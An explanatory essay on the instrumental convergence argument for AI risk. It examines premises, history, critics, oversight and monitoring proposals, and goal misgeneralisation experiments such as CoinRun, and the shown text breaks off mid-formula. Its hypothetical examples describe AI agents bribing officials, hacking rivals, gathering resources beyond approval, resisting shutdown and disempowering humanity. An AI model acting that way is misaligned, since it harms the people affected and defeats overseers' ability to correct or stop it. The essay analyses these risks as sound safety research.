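# Instrumental convergence and flexible goals: the argument that powerful AI will be dangerous

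## What does the argument say?

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same instrumental goals. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps to achieve something else. Money is the usual human example, since people with very different aims find it useful. For an artificial intelligence (AI), the candidates include computing power, access to other systems and its own continued operation. Since the late 2000s, philosophers and computer scientists have used this claim to argue that powerful AI would probably be dangerous even if its developers and users intended no harm. Their argument also depends on people leaving a lot unspecified when they tell an AI what to do, and having little control over which final goals it ends up with.

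Suppose a company that makes farm machinery tells an AI agent (a program that acts on its own over many steps) to "double our exports within two years". The agent can send email, spend from a budget, write software and hire contractors. The instruction specifies a result but not how to achieve it. Everyone at the company would be happy with some plans, such as finding distributors in Brazil or redesigning a seed drill for smaller farms. But the agent could also book domestic sales through a shell company abroad so that they count as exports, bribe customs officers, or break into a rival's order system.

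Nearly all of these plans, including the decent ones, are more likely to work if the agent has more money, computing power and access to the company's systems, and if nobody shuts it down partway through. The worry is about an agent that is far more capable than any sales department and picks its plan mainly by the chance that exports actually double. Such an agent may gather money and access well beyond anything the managers would approve, protect itself against cancellation, and be strong enough that nobody can reverse either.

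Set out in steps, the argument runs:

- P1 (brevity). People will give AI short instructions for complex results that are hard to reach.
- P2 (flexibility). Such instructions, and the training behind them, leave many plans and many final goals open.
- P3 (convergence). For most of these plans and goals, gaining resources, staying in operation and avoiding interference raise the chance of success.
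- P4 (selection). The AI picks plans largely by their chance of success, and nothing else in it holds it back enough.
- P5 (scale). The AI is able to carry those means far enough to do catastrophic harm, and does so.
- Conclusion. Powerful AI will probably be dangerous unless something specific prevents it.

This wording is a reconstruction from the work of several authors over some sixty years, none of whom is responsible for the exact phrasing. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson set out a closely related argument in *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024). Their four premises are that people will specify goals imperfectly, that a badly specified goal gives an AI reason to disrupt its surroundings for resources, that extreme disruption of this kind would cause human extinction, and that restrictions on a sufficiently powerful agent will fail. They assume an agent capable of arbitrarily powerful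 optimisation, and so assume much of what P5 has to establish. They take no position on whether the argument succeeds.

### What each step adds

P1 is a forecast about how people will use AI. Minsky (1984), in the "Society of Mind" version of his epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names*, expected that users would express what they wanted done and large "intention-understanding programs" would write the code. How hard the result is to achieve matters as much as how short the instruction is. If the company asks for its catalogue in Portuguese, the obvious plan works nearly every time, and extra money or computers add almost nothing. But an attempt to double exports in two years may well fail, so anything that improves the odds is worth having. If people gave AI only easy tasks, or long lists of exact steps, an AI that followed its instructions would have few plans to choose from and little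 use for more resources.

A short instruction, such as "Stop", can leave few options open. An experienced export manager asked to "double our exports" would understand without being told that the plan should be legal and shouldn't bankrupt the firm. P2 is therefore the separate claim that many plans and many final goals remain after the instruction and the training have ruled others out. If the only ones left were the plans the managers had in mind and the goals the developers intended, the agent would have no dangerous option to pick.

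Without P3, an AI with a wide choice would be unreliable in scattered ways. One export agent might flood a market with seed drills while another bought up a Danish competitor, and nobody could predict that either would resist a shutdown. Convergence implies that different agents would err in similar ways. It also lets someone who knows nothing about an agent's final goals predict some of its instrumental goals, provided that the agent is minimally rational about means. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses convergence for this kind of prediction.

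P3 concerns what would help an agent, which is very different from what the agent would actually do, the subject of P4. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives himself as an example. Money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Similarly, control of the customs service would greatly improve a human export director's figures, but she doesn't try to take it over. According to P4, an AI would lack such restraints, or have them too weakly to matter when they got in the way of its success.

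Skill at planning may make this worse. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work, makes a comparison to chess, where two very powerful engines are more likely than two weak ones to solve a problem in the same way. As agents get better at finding what works, their individual quirks have less influence on what they do. But this holds only for agents that choose actions by what works, and P4 is the premise that AIs will do so. Without P4, the argument is only a list of things an AI would find useful.

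An AI can also grab resources without causing a catastrophe. Most people pursue money by working for it, as Thorstad points out. Far fewer would rob a bank, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity. If an export agent quietly doubled its own computing budget and ignored a cancellation notice, that would be a scandal for the company and perhaps a crime, but it would not threaten humanity. P5 adds catastrophic pursuit, which means taking an instrumental goal so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. The premise covers both being able to go that far and actually doing so.

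The exports case shows why the second of these is not obvious. Doubling exports is a finite target with a deadline, and once customs figures confirm that it has been met, further resources seem pointless. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) replies with the example of an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check their number and specification repeatedly, though each check would be worth a little less than the last. But he says this continues only while acquiring resources has no relevant drawback for the agent and no other action has a higher expected value for it. An export agent working among competitors, auditors and police may not meet both conditions, at least until it is strong enough to ignore them.

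### Flexible means and flexible goals

P2 mentions plans and final goals separately because "flexibility" can mean two things here. Flexibility of means is the range of plans that satisfy an instruction, from which the AI must choose. Flexibility of goals is the range of final goals an AI could have, given its intelligence and training. The argument can use either kind of flexibility.

Flexibility of means is enough to make even an obedient AI dangerous. Suppose the export agent has exactly the final goal that the company gave it. Everything it does, including the bribes and the break-in, is meant to double exports, and after two years exports have doubled. Thorstad quotes a starker case from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a superintelligent system to find a cure for cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks the system, still pursuing that goal, has induced tumours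 in every living human being, because mass trials are the fastest way to test millions of compounds.

In this version, the argument requires an agent that is "obedient" to the instruction it already has, so that it treats a later order to cancel as another obstacle to doubling exports. An agent that obeyed its managers from day to day would stop when they told it to, which would remove much of the danger. Which kind of obedience real systems would have depends on how developers build and train them, and convergence alone does not determine it.

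Flexible goals can lead to danger in a different way. Suppose that during training the agent's developers rewarded real growth in exports, and that in every practice task exports grew when more containers left the port. The agent did well, but its final goal became getting containers out of the port, full or empty. Specialists call it goal misgeneralisation when an AI that did well in training competently pursues a different goal in new situations. The agent is misaligned, meaning that it has or acts on goals that its developers or users did not intend.

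Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, where intelligence means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A highly intelligent agent therefore need not decide that departing containers are a silly thing to care about, and it can use all of its skill to pursue them. It may also serve the company well for months, since a successful agent keeps its budget and stays in service. Bostrom warns against taking comfort from such a period, because the agent would turn on people as soon as it expected to get more of what it pursues that way than by cooperating with them.

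The two versions of the argument depend on the premises in different ways. P1 matters a great deal for the obedient agent, because the short instruction leaves the plans open, and P3 has to hold across the many plans for a single goal. For the container agent, the company's wording hardly matters, and P3 has to hold across many possible goals. An objection can therefore succeed against one version but fail against the other. For example, evidence that AI systems reliably understand what a manager means would count heavily against the story of the bribes and the break-in, but it would count little against the story of an agent that understands the manager perfectly and pursues containers anyway.

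### Where the parts came from

The oldest part of the argument is that what people ask for can differ from what they want. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Wiener (1960) compared learning machines with the literal-minded magic of fables. In one such tale, the sorcerer's apprentice orders a broom to carry water and nearly drowns before his master comes home. Wiener also warned that a bottle factory run for maximum productivity may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable stock before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. A machine that learns strategy from war games may win "on points" at the cost of national survival. If people cannot step in once a machine has started, he wrote, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

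That covers much of P2, and Wiener's stress on speed belongs with P5, since a machine that works faster than people can understand may finish before anyone knows that they should switch it off. But Wiener doesn't describe convergence. The bottle factory ruins its owner by overproducing and does nothing to keep itself running. Wiener did fear that machines might come to dominate people, but his reason was that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together, as many Romans with clever Greek slaves must have found.

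Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, had described both kinds of flexibility by 1984. He warned that the more freedom people give their servants, human or programmed, to choose their methods, the more they expose themselves to accidents. He also warned that if programs make themselves ever more powerful, the slightest careless mistake in their design could lead them to put their own goals ahead of their makers' goals. Later writers also connect him with the first well-known example of convergence, in which an AI given the task of proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, takes over the Earth's resources to build more computers. However, according to *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, an entry on the website Alignment Forum, the idea only "possibly originates" with Minsky, in slightly different words. In this example, unlike in Wiener's factory example,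 a harmless mathematical task gives an AI a reason to take resources that everyone else needs.

Stephen Omohundro turned the example into a general claim in two 2008 papers. He argued that all advanced AI systems are likely to show certain "basic drives", meaning tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom then gave convergence its standard definition and combined it with the orthogonality thesis. He argued that, together, they mean nobody can safely assume that a superintelligence whose final goal is to calculate the digits of pi would leave human interests alone, because people are made of usable matter and might interfere. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) developed the case. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini's review *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cites the book for the step from gathering power to open conflict, in which AI systems disempower people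 to limit interference and seize resources that people rely on.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares presented the argument to general readers in 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Instrumental Convergence*, a page of the book's online supplement, they compare instrumental goals to refuelling, since drivers have many destinations but almost all of them have to stop for fuel. On the same page they make a claim very close to P4: whatever its goals, a superintelligence would prefer plans that are more likely to succeed, and so would also prefer fast plans and plans that leave few decisions to anyone else.

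### What the argument does not assume

The argument does not require malice. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) treats catastrophe as a possible by-product of an agent's other tendencies, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes the related point that the original goal need not be harmful either. Doubling exports, for example, is a reasonable goal. The export agent has no hostility toward the people whose port it takes over, but they are in its way or have something it can use.

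The argument depends on a system being very good at tasks that are useful for gaining power, where power is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. Bales and colleagues note that it does not require AI to become conscious, to count as a person or to have humanlike beliefs and desires.

The agent does not have to value power for its own sake. Bostrom dislikes Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge like hunger. People file tax returns without any urge to do so, because trouble with the authorities would interfere with things they do care about. Similarly, an AI could protect its own operation without valuing its survival as an end in itself. If developers did build an AI to want power, we would not need instrumental convergence to argue that it is dangerous.

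The argument still assumes that the AI pursues goals and makes plans, or at least behaves as though it does, and critics have challenged this. Bales and colleagues report a standard defence, that people will build goal-directed systems because they are useful for complex work. They also report Eric Drexler's reply that developers can and should build advanced AI without goals of the relevant kind. The export agent has its goal by stipulation, but a real system might turn out to be a looser collection of habits.

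The conclusion also has an exception, "unless something specific prevents it". Training that gives an AI strong scruples would make P4 false, and firm limits on its access might make P5 false. A sceptic can fairly object that developers already work on both, so a warning about AI without safeguards has little relevance to the AI that companies will build. The argument then depends on how well the safeguards work against a very capable agent.

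Even without the exception, the conclusion is a claim about probability. Bales and colleagues advise readers to treat arguments of this kind as meant to show plausibility rather than proof. All the premises must be true, so the probability of the whole is found by multiplying the probability of each premise, assuming the earlier ones are true (Joe Carlsmith states his longer, six-premise version in this conditional form). Someone who gives each of the five premises 80% arrives at about 33% for all of them, and getting past 50% takes about 87% for each. These figures are only an illustration, and they leave out every other way AI could do harm. A person can therefore find each premise likely and still reject the claim that the conclusion is probable, though a one-in-three chance of permanent disempowerment would be enough to worry about.

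## How much choice does a short instruction leave to an AI?

A rough count shows the gap between a short instruction and a full plan. Suppose doubling exports takes 50 decisions, such as which country to enter first, whom to hire and what to charge, and each decision has 10 options. If the options combine freely, there are 10⁵⁰ possible plans. Information theory measures such a choice in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Picking one plan takes about 166 bits, because 2¹⁶⁶ is roughly 10⁵⁰.

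An 80-character instruction supplies far fewer than the 166 bits needed to pick out one of 2¹⁶⁶ plans. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated how much information English carries by having people guess a text letter by letter. If all 26 letters were equally likely, each would carry 4.7 bits, but real letters are easier to guess because, for example, E is common and H often follows T. Shannon estimated roughly one bit per letter for a reader who already knows the preceding hundred letters or so. At that rate, 80 characters carry about 80 bits, so there are about 2⁸⁰ plausible English sentences of that length. If the 2¹⁶⁶ plans were divided evenly among those sentences, each sentence would still cover 2⁸⁶ plans, or roughly 8 × 10²⁵.

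Even a large error in Shannon's figure wouldn't change this result much. Teahan and Cleary (1996), in *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models*, give his lower and upper bounds as 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character, which would leave between 2¹¹⁸ and 2⁶² plans. The number of decisions matters more, and the figure of 50 is invented. With 50 decisions, at one bit per character, two sentences totalling 166 characters would carry enough information to single out one plan. But a real export drive might involve 5,000 decisions, and singling out one plan would then take about 3,000 words.

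Even that assumes the managers and the agent had agreed on a code in which each possible text stood for a particular plan, and ordinary English isn't such a code. Most of the information in "Double our exports within two years" specifies the result, and very little of it constrains the decisions about hiring and prices.

### Shared background

In this count, the agent knows nothing about the company's wishes except the sentence. Shannon's experiment also shows how much difference prior knowledge can make. One of his subjects correctly guessed 89 of the 129 characters in a passage. Shannon replaced each correctly guessed character with a dash, leaving only 40 characters. Most people could not read the result, but the subject's "identical twin", who would make the same guesses, could restore the whole passage from it.

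An agent that shares the managers' background is in a similar position. If common sense about business and law rules out 8 of the 10 options at every decision, 2⁵⁰ plans remain. That is 50 bits of choice, less than an 80-character sentence can carry. A real agent could narrow the choice further by reading the company's contracts, accounts and old emails. Many of the remaining plans would differ only in ways that nobody cares about, such as whether to ring a distributor on Tuesday or Wednesday. Counting bits cannot show whether most of the plans that would work are harmful.

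The count shows that the words alone cannot narrow the choice far enough. The agent has to narrow it further by acting on what it already knows about people's wishes.

### Tasks that people can describe only by their outcome

Longer instructions would leave an AI less choice, but Barnett and Gillen (2024) argue in *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* that nobody could write them for some of the most valuable jobs. They give the example of asking for a cake, where you can either give the baker exact steps or let the baker work them out. Nobody knows the exact steps for curing cancer, so people can only describe success, for example as a treatment that removes every cancer cell and leaves the patient otherwise unharmed.

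Barnett and Gillen call a task "hard" if very few of the possible sequences of actions succeed, if people have to specify it by its outcome, and if it involves many kinds of problems that the AI did not meet in training. They have in mind projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American effort to build an atomic bomb. They write that scientists on that project invented Monte Carlo methods, which solve difficult calculations by random sampling. The original orders could not have called for these methods, because they did not exist yet.

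They argue that developers could in principle prepare an AI for every such surprise in advance, but there are so many possible obstacles that this would take a huge amount of computation. It is more efficient to build an AI that keeps track of the outcome and works out a response when it runs into trouble. The AI then judges each improvised response by whether it still leads to the outcome. So it makes many of its choices in situations that the person who wrote the instruction did not foresee, where the instruction offers little guidance beyond the result it specifies.

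This is a good argument about hard tasks, but P1 also requires that people give such tasks to AI, and much useful work is easier. Barnett and Gillen grant that writing relatively simple code is economically useful without all of these features, and that an AI could do it safely. They also don't claim that an AI must pursue its outcome by any means necessary, because constraints can apply to how it gets there. Doubling exports falls between simple coding and the hard tasks. Firms have done it before, and a consultant could write down many of the steps, but a new tariff or a rival's price cut would still force the agent to improvise.

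### Why people would pay for this

Delegating a job saves little if the customer must first work out how to do it. *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, an essay on Cold Takes, a blog about the future of AI, describes someone typing "Please buy me a great TV for a great price" to an assistant that can use a web browser and make limited payments from a bank account. The assistant is useful partly because it may find a deal the customer would never have thought of, or bargain with a seller. The same freedom to choose its methods would let it deceive the seller, or find and exploit a security flaw in the shop's website.

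The essay does not predict that shopping assistants will do this. Companies would probably notice and stop it, though its author worries that they would stop only what they could detect. The essay also assumes that people will keep pushing AI to be more ambitious. If one team uses AI to plan, market and recruit for a successful snack company, another may want its AI to build a more aggressive competitor.

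Writers who are much less worried also expect people to delegate. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), discuss "language agents", programs that repeatedly call on a language model to plan and act, and that store their goals as ordinary sentences. They expect such agents to spread because they are good at long-term work and people can direct them in plain language. These forecasts are based on incentives, not on data about what people ask AI to do. But if pessimists and optimists both expect people to give capable agents a goal in a sentence, P1 is among the less contested premises.

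### Would an AI misread the instruction?

In Russell's well-known illustration of what might go wrong, an AI gives everyone tumours to find a cancer cure sooner. Someone dies of cancer every 3.5 seconds in the passage Thorstad quotes, so the people in the story have an excellent reason to ask for speed, but their instruction doesn't mention consent.

Adding a condition to an instruction might not narrow the AI's choices much. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) quotes an example from Nate Soares in which people tell a superintelligent system to cure cancer without harming the patient. This instruction still doesn't rule out stealing resources, spreading robotic laboratories at the expense of the biosphere, or kidnapping people for tests.

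Thorstad objects that this worry applies to machines that cannot understand people, as do Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini. It makes sense for systems whose developers have to write the goal as a formula. In one experiment, researchers wanted an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The agent learned to flip the red brick over. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that one could tell a language agent to put the red brick on top of the blue one, and its language model would interpret this as ruling out flipping the brick. People could also add limits in plain words, such as "Do not harm humans".

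They think this matters a great deal. Joe Carlsmith's estimates give about a 10% chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI once artificial general intelligence exists. Starting from those estimates, they work through one example that lowers the figure to 0.05% and a more cautious one that lowers it to 1.9%. Part of the reduction comes from people being able to read a language agent's plans, which is a separate advantage. They also chose the sizes of the reductions for illustration, so the calculations show only how far the risk would fall if their view were right.

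Thorstad tried Russell's case on GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best language model available. He asked it to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it produced a list of sensible strategies. He then asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It answered that it would not, because the point was to save lives and reduce suffering.

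This was an easy test. Thorstad described the terrible plan himself, so the model only had to recognise that it was terrible, and its answer had no consequences. An agent would have to spot the fault in its own plan, probably a less obviously terrible one, while the plan was otherwise going well. Still, the exchange is decent evidence that misunderstanding the request wouldn't lead a language model to choose Russell's plan.

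The usual reply is that understanding what someone wants is different from acting on it. A tax adviser may know exactly what the drafters of a law hoped to prevent, and use that knowledge to get round the law. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's own paper includes a case that supports this reply. InstructGPT, an early model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, understood a question about how to steal without getting caught, and answered it. The essay on Cold Takes goes further and suggests that an AI trained on human ratings might learn to give whatever answers its judges will believe. Such an AI would need to understand people very well, and would get better at pleasing them without necessarily serving them any better. How likely training is to produce such an AI depends on which final goals training can instil.

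Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider a related worry, that a future model inside a language agent might have its own goals and slip them into a plan for, say, a Valentine's Day party. They answer that the model would not know its outputs were steering an agent, and that it could pursue a long plan only by leaving notes in a memory that people can read. This answer is persuasive for the simple agents they describe, in which a general language model handles one prompt at a time. But it would not apply to a model that developers had trained to run an agent, or to one that could infer from its prompts that it was running an agent.

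The objection weakens the story of the literal-minded machine, though it does not make a capable agent safe. Anyone who tells Russell's story has to explain why a system that knows people don't want tumours would cause them anyway. The explanation has to come from P4 or from the AI's final goals. If an AI reliably did what people meant, short instructions would be mostly harmless.

Short instructions would not be entirely harmless even with a well-meaning AI, because people often have no settled intention for it to understand. Suppose the export agent discovers that it could buy up a year's supply of a bearing that every rival needs. The managers have never thought about this. Some would be delighted and others appalled, and their lawyers might disagree too. The agent would have to predict what the managers would approve of if they considered it, or ask them.

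### Can people narrow the choice?

Longer instructions are the simplest way to narrow the choice, and they work for problems that people can foresee. For other problems, managers would have to rely on general rules. Barnett and Gillen warn against "shallow constraints", which are easy to state but fail when a capable agent searches for a way round them. For example, an agent that may not make false statements can still mislead a customs officer by choosing which true things to tell him. A rule against misleading anyone is better, but then the agent has to judge what other people will come to believe, and the managers have to trust its judgement.

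Broad rules can also make an AI less useful. An agent that is forbidden to do anything that could harm a person cannot run a drug trial. Barnett and Gillen point out that the law defines murder by outcome, intent and causal influence instead of listing forbidden methods. This works much better than a list, though some cases remain unclear. Barnett and Gillen don't rule out good constraints for AI, but they think the constraints must hold up against an agent that is looking for loopholes.

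A manager who approves each step does not have to foresee every decision at the start. In the example with 50 decisions, the agent could list the ten options each time and let the manager choose. Each choice supplies about 3.3 bits, so the manager eventually supplies all 166 bits, and makes each choice knowing how the earlier ones turned out. A manager who only approves or rejects the agent's favourite option supplies less information, but can still stop the agent from paying a bribe.

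Human review slows a project down. Barnett and Gillen consider AI that speeds up research thirtyfold, and they calculate that it would be doing 97% of the work. If people's reviews took a tenth of the time that the whole project used to take, the project could go at most ten times faster. The reviewers also have to understand what they are approving. When Barnett and Gillen discuss who should decide what an AI learns next, they say that a person who defers to the AI's suggestions has left the decision to the AI, though that person might still block something obviously harmful. But the important cases may not be the obvious ones. Renting servers, opening a foreign subsidiary and hiring a customs broker are all ordinary steps, and a manager could approve each one without seeing what they would accomplish together.

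Other AI systems could do some of the checking. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that a model such as GPT-4 could grade every plan of a more advanced agent for effectiveness and danger. A failing grade would automatically block the agent. This would be far quicker than human review, but a weaker model may miss what is wrong with a stronger one's plan. A reader commenting on the forum version of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's paper also recalled that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked on a somewhat similar design, worried about attacks on the underlying model and proposed solutions with significant drawbacks.

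Drexler thinks human control is much less of a disadvantage than this for the most important decisions. Missile guidance and financial trading reward split-second reactions, so competition will push people to hand them over to AI. But in strategy, quality matters more than speed, and an AI that can make an excellent decision can also offer excellent options for a person to choose from. He gives the example of American nuclear strategy, which people have revised over decades even though it provides for an immediate response to an attack. By this reasoning, the export agent could set prices by itself and leave the board to decide whether to buy a competitor. The board would still depend on the agent's description of the options, and Drexler expects that competition could produce AI systems whose appealing proposals harm the people who accept them.

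He also proposes a more thorough change, to stop giving broad tasks to single agents. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines an AI service as one that delivers a bounded result for some task, such as translating a document, with bounded resources and in bounded time. In Drexler's version of cancer research, different systems model cells, develop techniques, carry out experiments and compare research proposals, while people decide what to fund, and patients, doctors and regulators keep their current roles. No system is told to cure cancer or to bring about any other particular state of the world. A system that did work outside its task would also waste effort, so developers who select for efficiency would tend to weed it out.

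This would shrink the choice that each instruction leaves open. Another advantage is that people already organise large projects in a similar way. Cancer research, for example, has never depended on one person with a one-line order. The exporter might use one service to forecast demand, another to draft contracts and a third to check customs rules, with a human director in charge. The director would have to break the job into parts, notice when a part was missing and carry information between services. A company would hope to avoid such chores by buying an agent.

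AI's development since 2019 has made the separation harder to rely on. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a later forum post by a reader who still agrees with much of the report, says that it neglected foundation models, large general models that developers adapt to many tasks. From the report, that reader had pictured developers training a new model from scratch for each task. Drexler has since restated his proposal with language models in mind, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, and still describes general intelligence as something that a flexible system of services can have. A general model can fill a narrow role, since even translation takes wide knowledge of the world. But the narrowness then comes from the limits that people place around the model, such as which files it can open and how long it may run. A company can quickly loosen those limits if doing so makes the model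 more useful.

Drexler concedes that there is no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, and he expects somebody to build general agents unless others actively prevent it, because so many people want to. But he claims that people don't need them, since services could do the same work. Barnett and Gillen doubt this for the hardest tasks. They argue that removing one bottleneck in a complex project only exposes the next, so a dramatic speed-up requires a system that can handle nearly every kind of bottleneck as it comes up, without waiting for people to define a new task.

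People would therefore lose more of an AI's usefulness by keeping control when they have less time. An exporter with two years to meet its target has time for a director to approve every new market and every large contract. A laboratory trying to finish thirty years of research in one year has about twelve days for each year of the old schedule, so it has much less time to review documents before signing them.

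## How widely could an AI's final goals vary?

The container agent knows what the company wants and pursues departing containers anyway. How worrying this is depends on which final goals a very intelligent system could have and which ones training is likely to produce.

### Why intelligence might not bring good goals

Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph. According to the orthogonality thesis, nearly every point on the graph is a possible agent, including a superintelligence whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay. He argues that an agent can search for the best means to any end, and that getting better at the search doesn't change the end. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system could not hold very complicated goals, and an intelligent system that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

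An obvious objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would realise that counting sand is pointless, or that hurting people is wrong, and would act on that. The philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, an AI could learn every moral truth and still carry on counting sand. Bostrom's argument does not depend on this view, however. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, an AI might have other desires strong enough to outweigh them, or it might be extremely intelligent without forming those beliefs. It might also work so differently from a human mind that it has nothing like beliefs and desires.

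Bostrom defines intelligence narrowly, as skill at reaching goals, which makes the thesis easier to defend. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man who is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday, and so would choose agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on any other day. Parfit argues that this preference is irrational, but the man could still be an excellent planner who books all his dental work for Tuesdays. Similarly, an AI might lack the kind of rationality that includes caring about the right things and still be very good at achieving its goals.

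This is a convincing defence of a fairly weak claim. Bostrom notes that the thesis concerns which combinations are logically possible, and that it does not imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence any particular goal. P2 is about the systems that companies will build, and it requires that training leaves their final goals open. That does not follow from the possibility of a sand-counting superintelligence.

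### Would a superintelligence change its mind?

The philosophers Müller and Cannon argued in 2021 that the usual case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. The first premise, that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, uses the word to mean general intelligence, the ability to match or exceed people in every area that matters. The second premise, the orthogonality thesis, uses it to mean only skill at reaching whatever goal one has. Müller and Cannon therefore think the premises can't be combined to support the conclusion. In their view, an AI that outdid people at everything would also outdo them at ethics, so it would see that killing everyone to make paperclips is wrong and adopt a better goal.

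Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that both premises require only skill at reaching goals. He agrees that a superintelligent AI could reflect on its final goal, but argues that it could judge other goals only by the standard of its present one. If something prompts a paperclip maximiser to consider preserving ecosystems instead, it will choose whichever goal leads to more paperclips, which will nearly always be the one it has. He describes one exception, in which a more powerful AI threatens to smash the maximiser but offers to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it switches to ecosystems. The maximiser then switches because doing so leads to more paperclips.

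Müller and Cannon also object that the standard story arbitrarily limits what an AI can think. In that story, a superintelligent Go player realises that it cannot win if someone turns it off, but never that killing all humans is bad or that it should keep promises. Häggström answers that the AI can consider these thoughts. It will correctly judge that killing people is not bad in itself if "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go". If "bad" means "causes suffering", it can agree that killing people is bad but have no reason to care.

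Häggström admits that this reply could fail if three claims are all true: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three. If they are all true, he concedes, most of his reasoning fails, because it assumes that an AI could have a stable paperclip goal. People might still be in danger, since it could be morally right to replace them with matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. Häggström doubts that all three claims hold and concludes that the risk remains above zero, which is much weaker than the claim that powerful AI will *probably* be dangerous.

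Häggström's reply works well for an AI that already has one clear final goal and judges everything by it. People usually have several conflicting concerns instead, and thinking can change which ones they act on. He suggests that this flexibility comes from confusion about our goals, not from greater intelligence. He may be right, but an AI that learned from human writing could have the same confusion. Whether it would reconsider a terrible plan would then depend on what it had learned in training.

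### From possible minds to trained ones

The AI researcher Richard Ngo recommends separating claims about training, the process that produces an AI, from claims about deployment, when people use the finished AI. The orthogonality thesis describes minds that could exist, however they came about. A forecast about real AI also requires the claim that the training that makes a system intelligent has little effect on which goals it ends up with.

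This further claim is true of only some methods. Reversing the scores that a simple chess program gives to winning and losing, as it searches through possible moves, would make it very good at losing. The same change would work much less well on IBM's Deep Blue, because its designers built in many rules of thumb for winning. Machine learning usually shapes skills and goals together, from the same data and rewards. Language models may be a partial exception, because they acquire most of their abilities from a huge body of text, and developers then use further training to shape what they do with those abilities. Ngo regards it as an open question how far the first stage also shapes their goals.

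*Breaking down the training/deployment dichotomy* points out that a system's situation can resemble training in some ways and deployment in others. Suppose the export agent passes all its safety tests but keeps learning from each month's shipping figures after it is deployed. It might then pick up the container goal after the company has stopped looking for such problems.

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that intelligence and values cannot be separated in language models. He starts with ordinary decisions. Someone buying a household product may consider its price, safety, reliability, looks and environmental impact, and nobody can list every such concern or say exactly how much each counts. Heylighen draws on the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, who held that achieving a goal means keeping many connected variables within acceptable limits rather than maximizing a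 single number. These variables interact in so many ways that no physical computer could work through all the outcomes.

An agent with a single goal and no other values would therefore have no practical way to tell which facts and actions are relevant. Philosophers and computer scientists call this the frame problem. In Heylighen's view, language models cope with it because they learn both knowledge and human values from human writing. He also says that they take their goals from users' prompts and lack the drive to maintain themselves that living things evolved. If he is right, a superintelligent paperclip maximiser could never work.

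An AI can pursue a goal without calculating every consequence of every action, which Heylighen is right to say it cannot do. Chess programs reliably play to win while examining only a tiny fraction of the possible games. An agent with a strange goal could also use a human sense of what matters as a tool, much as a burglar uses his knowledge of where people keep their valuables. Even if an intelligent agent does need several values, they might not be good ones. The export agent could care about departing containers, fast loading and the size of its own budget. Even if its goals came entirely from prompts, it would still choose the means when prompted to double exports.

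Heylighen's point about human writing is more persuasive as a claim about likelihood. Bostrom recognised that people might predict an AI's motives if it inherited them from a human, though he was thinking of a digital copy of a person's brain. A language model instead learns from an enormous record of what people want and why, so its goals are much less likely to resemble a random pick from Bostrom's graph.

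### The agent that ran past the coin

Even a correct reward can produce the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In reinforcement learning, a program, called an agent, tries out actions, and an algorithm adjusts it to take those that lead to reward more often. The researchers used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. The levels varied a lot, but during training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

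The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A crude program that moved and jumped to the right at random collected it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small advantage may have come entirely from avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

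To call this goal misgeneralisation, one has to distinguish an agent with the wrong goal from one that is merely lost. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations for a path τ that a program takes. Either it is an agent pursuing some reward R, or it is a "device" following some fixed rule d with no aim:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R)

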